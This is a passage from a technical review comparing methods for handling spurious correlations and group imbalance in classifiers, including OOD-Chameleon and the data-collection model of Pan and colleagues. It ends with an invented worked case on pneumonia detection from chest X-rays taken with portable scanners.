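| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert: CBLoss | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | Citybirds: ReWeight | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | Waterbirds: LISA | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds: LISA | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | Colored MNIST: LISA | 72.31 |
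| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | MetaShift: ReSample | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds: ReWeight | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++: Focal | 59.25 |

The closest-benchmark rule was best on four of the eight datasets and tied for best on NICO++, which Bell and colleagues take as support for choosing a method by similarity. But averaged over the eight datasets, the rule beat Group DRO by only 0.35 percentage points and trailed ReSample by 0.49.

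MetaShift accounts for most of that deficit, because LISA scores 7.69 points below ReSample there. Without MetaShift, the closest-benchmark rule would lead Group DRO by 0.91 points and ReSample by 0.54. But MetaShift belongs in the comparison because it shows what happens when the closest benchmark isn't close. Its K is 0.18, compared with 0.80 for Colored MNIST. The K values for CelebA and CheXpert are even further apart, at 2.39 and 1.35.

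These margins are too small to justify a general recommendation. If the eight datasets were a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval for the rule's average lead would run from about −1.3 to 2.0 points against Group DRO and from −3.0 to 2.0 against ReSample. Some of the individual wins are also weak evidence. The win on Waterbirds relies on Citybirds, which is almost the same dataset, and the win on Dollar Street relies on Focal's lead on NICO++, which may come from a single training run.

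The rule can also switch methods over a tiny difference in K. Waterbirds and Citybirds both have a K of 1.32, but LISA did best on one and ReWeight on the other.

The evidence for averaging only over valid benchmarks is a little better. ReSample beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets, counting a near tie on CivilComments. Coin flips would give six or more wins out of nine about a quarter of the time. Both averaging rules also seem to have an unfair advantage, because they give the same method for every test dataset, which suggests that the averages include the dataset under test.

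For seven of the datasets, Bell and colleagues also report the best score of any method. On average, ReSample scores 1.3 points below that best score, the closest-benchmark rule 2.0 points below and Group DRO 2.3 points below. ReSample is therefore a reasonable default when group labels are available. K is still useful for diagnosing a dataset, but these results don't justify calculating it just to pick a method.

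### Training a model to choose the method

Jiang and Teney replaced such rules with a trained selector, OOD-Chameleon. Its input is a short description of the training set:

- their three measures of spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance, calculated from the group counts;
- the number of training examples and, for synthetic data, the number of input dimensions;
- the *availability* of the attribute, meaning how easy it is to detect compared with the label.

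The estimate of availability in photos uses image features from a pretrained network. It is the average distance from each image's features to the centre of its class, divided by the average distance to the centre of its attribute value. A high ratio means that images with the same attribute value form tight clusters. Like K, this ratio captures something that group counts miss, but it doesn't require training a model on the new data.

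They built the selector for images in four steps:

1. Resample CelebA into 720 tasks with 200, 500 or 1,000 training images each. The tasks use four pairs of label and attribute, such as an open mouth and lipstick, with many different degrees of shift.
2. Train five methods on every task and measure their worst-group error on balanced test data. The methods are ERM, Group DRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment, which demands a larger margin on small groups.
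3. Mark a method as suitable for a task if its error is within 5 percentage points of the lowest.
4. Train a small neural network on 80% of the tasks to predict the suitable methods from the description.

For a new dataset, the user chooses the method with the highest predicted score. The next table gives the average worst-group error in percent, so lower is better. The CelebA columns use the remaining 20% of the tasks, and the MetaShift columns use 129 tasks from a dataset the selector was not trained on.

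| Choice of method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet-18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method for each task, known afterwards | 44.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 27.2 |
| Always undersampling | 49.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 28.3 |
| "Global best" | 51.3 | 43.4 | 42.4 | 31.7 |
| Random choice | 53.4 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 32.3 |
| Always ERM | 57.8 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.6 |

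The selector picked a suitable method for 75% to 81% of the tasks. It did about as well on MetaShift as on CelebA, so it must have learned something that isn't specific to one dataset.

OOD-Chameleon's advantage depends on the baseline. It beats "global best", which is supposed to be the single method that does best over the collection of tasks, by 3.4 to 4.5 points. But always undersampling also beats "global best" in every column, and OOD-Chameleon beats undersampling by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. On Office-Home, whose groups are naturally uneven, OOD-Chameleon beats "global best" by just 0.3 points with ResNet-18 and 0.9 with CLIP.

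Jiang and Teney also trained a decision tree, whose rules people can read. It did almost as well as the neural network, choosing a suitable method 73.1% of the time on CelebA with ResNet-18, against 75.0% for the network. The tree tends to select undersampling when the shift is severe and the dataset isn't too small, and logit adjustment when the shift is large but there are few examples. Group DRO is more useful with plenty of data and a fairly large shift. For mild shifts, the tree tends to select ERM or oversampling.

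A nearest-neighbour selector copies the choice from the most similar tasks, which is similar to choosing the benchmark with the closest K. It picked a suitable method only 38.6% of the time, but its worst-group error was only 1.6 points higher than OOD-Chameleon's.

Most of these experiments fitted only a linear classifier to frozen features. When Jiang and Teney trained the whole ResNet-18 on the CelebA tasks, OOD-Chameleon's error fell from 47.7% to 34.8%, a far larger change than the difference between the selector and undersampling. They give no results for always undersampling when the whole network is trained, so the selector's benefit in that case is unknown.

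The selector handles only two classes and two attribute values, and its candidate methods don't include DFR or CRT. The largest datasets used to test it had 3,000 training examples. It can work with attribute values inferred by clustering, which changed the share of suitable choices by between −6.5 and +2.8 points. But every candidate method except ERM needs group labels for training.

### Which examples to collect

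Another option, where possible, is to collect more data. Pan and colleagues argue that aiming for equal groups, the usual advice, is not always necessary or the fastest way to improve.

In their model, one feature depends on the label and another on the attribute, and each follows a bell curve around one of two opposite centres. The numbers m₁ and m₂ measure how well each feature separates its two values. For any mix of training data, the best linear classifier depends on two further numbers. The first, τ, is the weight on the attribute feature relative to the label feature, and the second, b, is a bias towards one label. The accuracy on a group is then

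Φ((m₁ ± τm₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The first sign is plus if the attribute matches the label, and the second is plus for the label that b favours when it is positive. (The formula in the body of the paper has a sign error for one label, but the appendix uses the correct terms.)

If m₁ and m₂ are both 2, a classifier with τ = 0 and b = 0 has an accuracy of Φ(√2), or 92.1%, on every group. Raising τ to 0.5 increases accuracy to 97% on groups where the attribute matches the label but lowers it to 74% on groups where it doesn't, so the average falls to 85%.

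Balanced training data and pure attribute imbalance both give τ = 0 and b = 0. A line of unbalanced mixes is therefore exactly as good as the balanced mix, and mixes near that line are almost as good.

No mix can do better than balance in this model, because the classifier that is best for balanced training data is also best for balanced test data. In experiments on a synthetic version of Waterbirds, however, the best tenth of 343 mixes had an average group accuracy of 95.9% to 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for balanced data. Pan and colleagues picked these mixes after one training run each, so part of the difference is probably luck.

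One method for deciding what data to collect adjusts the class share and the fraction of matching attributes in each class along the *gradient*, the direction in which average group accuracy rises fastest. It estimates m₁ and m₂ from the four group accuracies of one ERM model. If the estimates are unreliable, the suggested fallback is to use only the signs of the gradient.

They compared the gradient method with balancing, which moves towards equal groups, using three starting mixes on each of four datasets and adding the same number of examples each time. After 15 steps, the gradient method had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points (6.5 on average). However, they chose starting mixes for which their theory predicted a large difference. They expect no advantage over balancing when the two classes are the same size and the only problem is a spurious correlation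 that is equally strong in both.

The gradient can also set the target for resampling. In one training set with groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444 images, full oversampling repeats each image in the smallest group about 229 times, compared with about 31 times for the gradient target. Worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with full oversampling and 54.1% with the gradient target. The paper's comparison for undersampling is unreliable because the reported worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than the average group accuracy (77.7%), which is impossible.

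### A worked case: pneumonia and portable scanners

Suppose a hospital wants to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It has used portable scanners mainly for very ill patients, who often have pneumonia, but it is about to start using them for routine checks. The scanner type leaves visible traces in the image, so a model could use it as a shortcut. These counts are invented:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
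|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 720 | 180 | 400 |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumonia, portable scanner | 920 | 230 | 400 |
| No pneumonia, fixed scanner | 8,280 | 2,070 | 400 |

The hospital should keep all images of one patient in the same split, or the test may reward the model for recognizing patients.

The training counts give these measurements:

| Measurement | Result |
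|---|---|
| Odds of pneumonia from class frequencies alone | 1 to 11.5 |
| Effect of a fixed scanner | Divides the odds by 9 |
| Combined odds of pneumonia with a fixed scanner | 1 to 104 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.33 |
| Normalized label entropy | 0.40 |
| Normalized attribute entropy | 0.64 |
| Missing groups | None |

The dataset combines class imbalance with a spurious correlation, much as CelebA does. As in Waterbirds, the attribute imbalance comes mostly from the class imbalance.

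Counts don't show whether the model uses the scanner, so the hospital should train three models: one with ERM, one weighted by class and one weighted by group. If the probabilities they assign to the correct label for pneumonia patients on fixed scanners are typically 10%, 30% and 40%, respectively, K is log(40/10), or about 1.4. Class weighting accounts for log(30/10), or about 1.1, and only the remaining 0.3 comes from also correcting for the scanner. Three benchmarks (CheXpert, Waterbirds and Citybirds) have a K within 0.1 of this, but each has a different best method, so K doesn't determine which method to choose here.

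A sensible shortlist is ERM, class-balanced retraining of the last layer (CRT) and ReSample with the four groups. OOD-Chameleon's rules favor undersampling, but that would leave 80 images per group, or 320 of the 10,000. This might be enough to fit a last layer but not a whole network. The dataset is also more than three times as large as any that Jiang and Teney used to test the selector.

The hospital will have trouble tuning these methods because, with 20 validation images in the rarest group, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* argues that evaluations that make tuning easier overestimate how robust methods are in practice. Cross-validation over the combined training and validation data would use all 100 rare images and cut the standard error to about 5 points. The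 hospital should still try only a few settings per method.

If the hospital can afford to label 500 more images, it can use Pan and colleagues' model to compare ways to spend that budget. The results below assume m₁ = m₂ = 2, but a real hospital would estimate both values from its ERM model.

| 500 new training images | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None collected | 83% | 51% |
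| No pneumonia, portable scanner | 83% | 52% |
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 84% | 55% |
| Split among the three small groups by their shortfall from 25% | 86% | 63% |
| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 88% | 70% |

Adding images of healthy patients from portable scanners brings that group closer to 25% of the data but barely helps, because it weakens the spurious correlation while worsening the class imbalance. Adding images of pneumonia patients from fixed scanners reduces both problems, but these patients are the hardest to find, so the hospital should compare the gain with the cost per image.

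Alloula and colleagues give a reason to check this prediction before paying for more data from a subgroup. The extra data may not help if the network already represents the subgroup's members like other patients with the same label. They recommend reporting the uncertainty of such estimates, especially from small samples, and asking domain experts whether the explanation is plausible. They also warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid investing in data for marginalized groups.

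Several results would suggest that the hospital has chosen the wrong method or misunderstood the problem:

| Warning sign | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Both class accuracies rise on data like the training set, but accuracy on pneumonia with fixed scanners stays low | The model has corrected the class imbalance by relying on the scanner | Balance the groups instead of the classes |
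| Group weighting does no better than class weighting | The scanner matters little, or 80 images are too few | Test whether a simple classifier can identify the scanner, then collect more of the rare group |
| Accuracy on the 80 rare training images is near 100% but far lower on new ones | The network has memorized them | Use fewer repeats or a stronger penalty, or retrain only the last layer |
| Worst-group accuracy rises but AUROC doesn't | The method has mostly moved the decision threshold | Keep ERM and set the threshold according to the cost of each error |
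| The best method changes with the random seed | The differences are within the noise | Take the simplest of the leading methods |
| Accuracy falls at another hospital on every group | The images or the disease may look different there | Collect labelled images from that hospital |

The hospital should use the test set only for the final comparison. Even then, a 3-point lead for ReSample over CRT in the rarest group would be a difference of only three patients, because that group has 100 patients in the test set.
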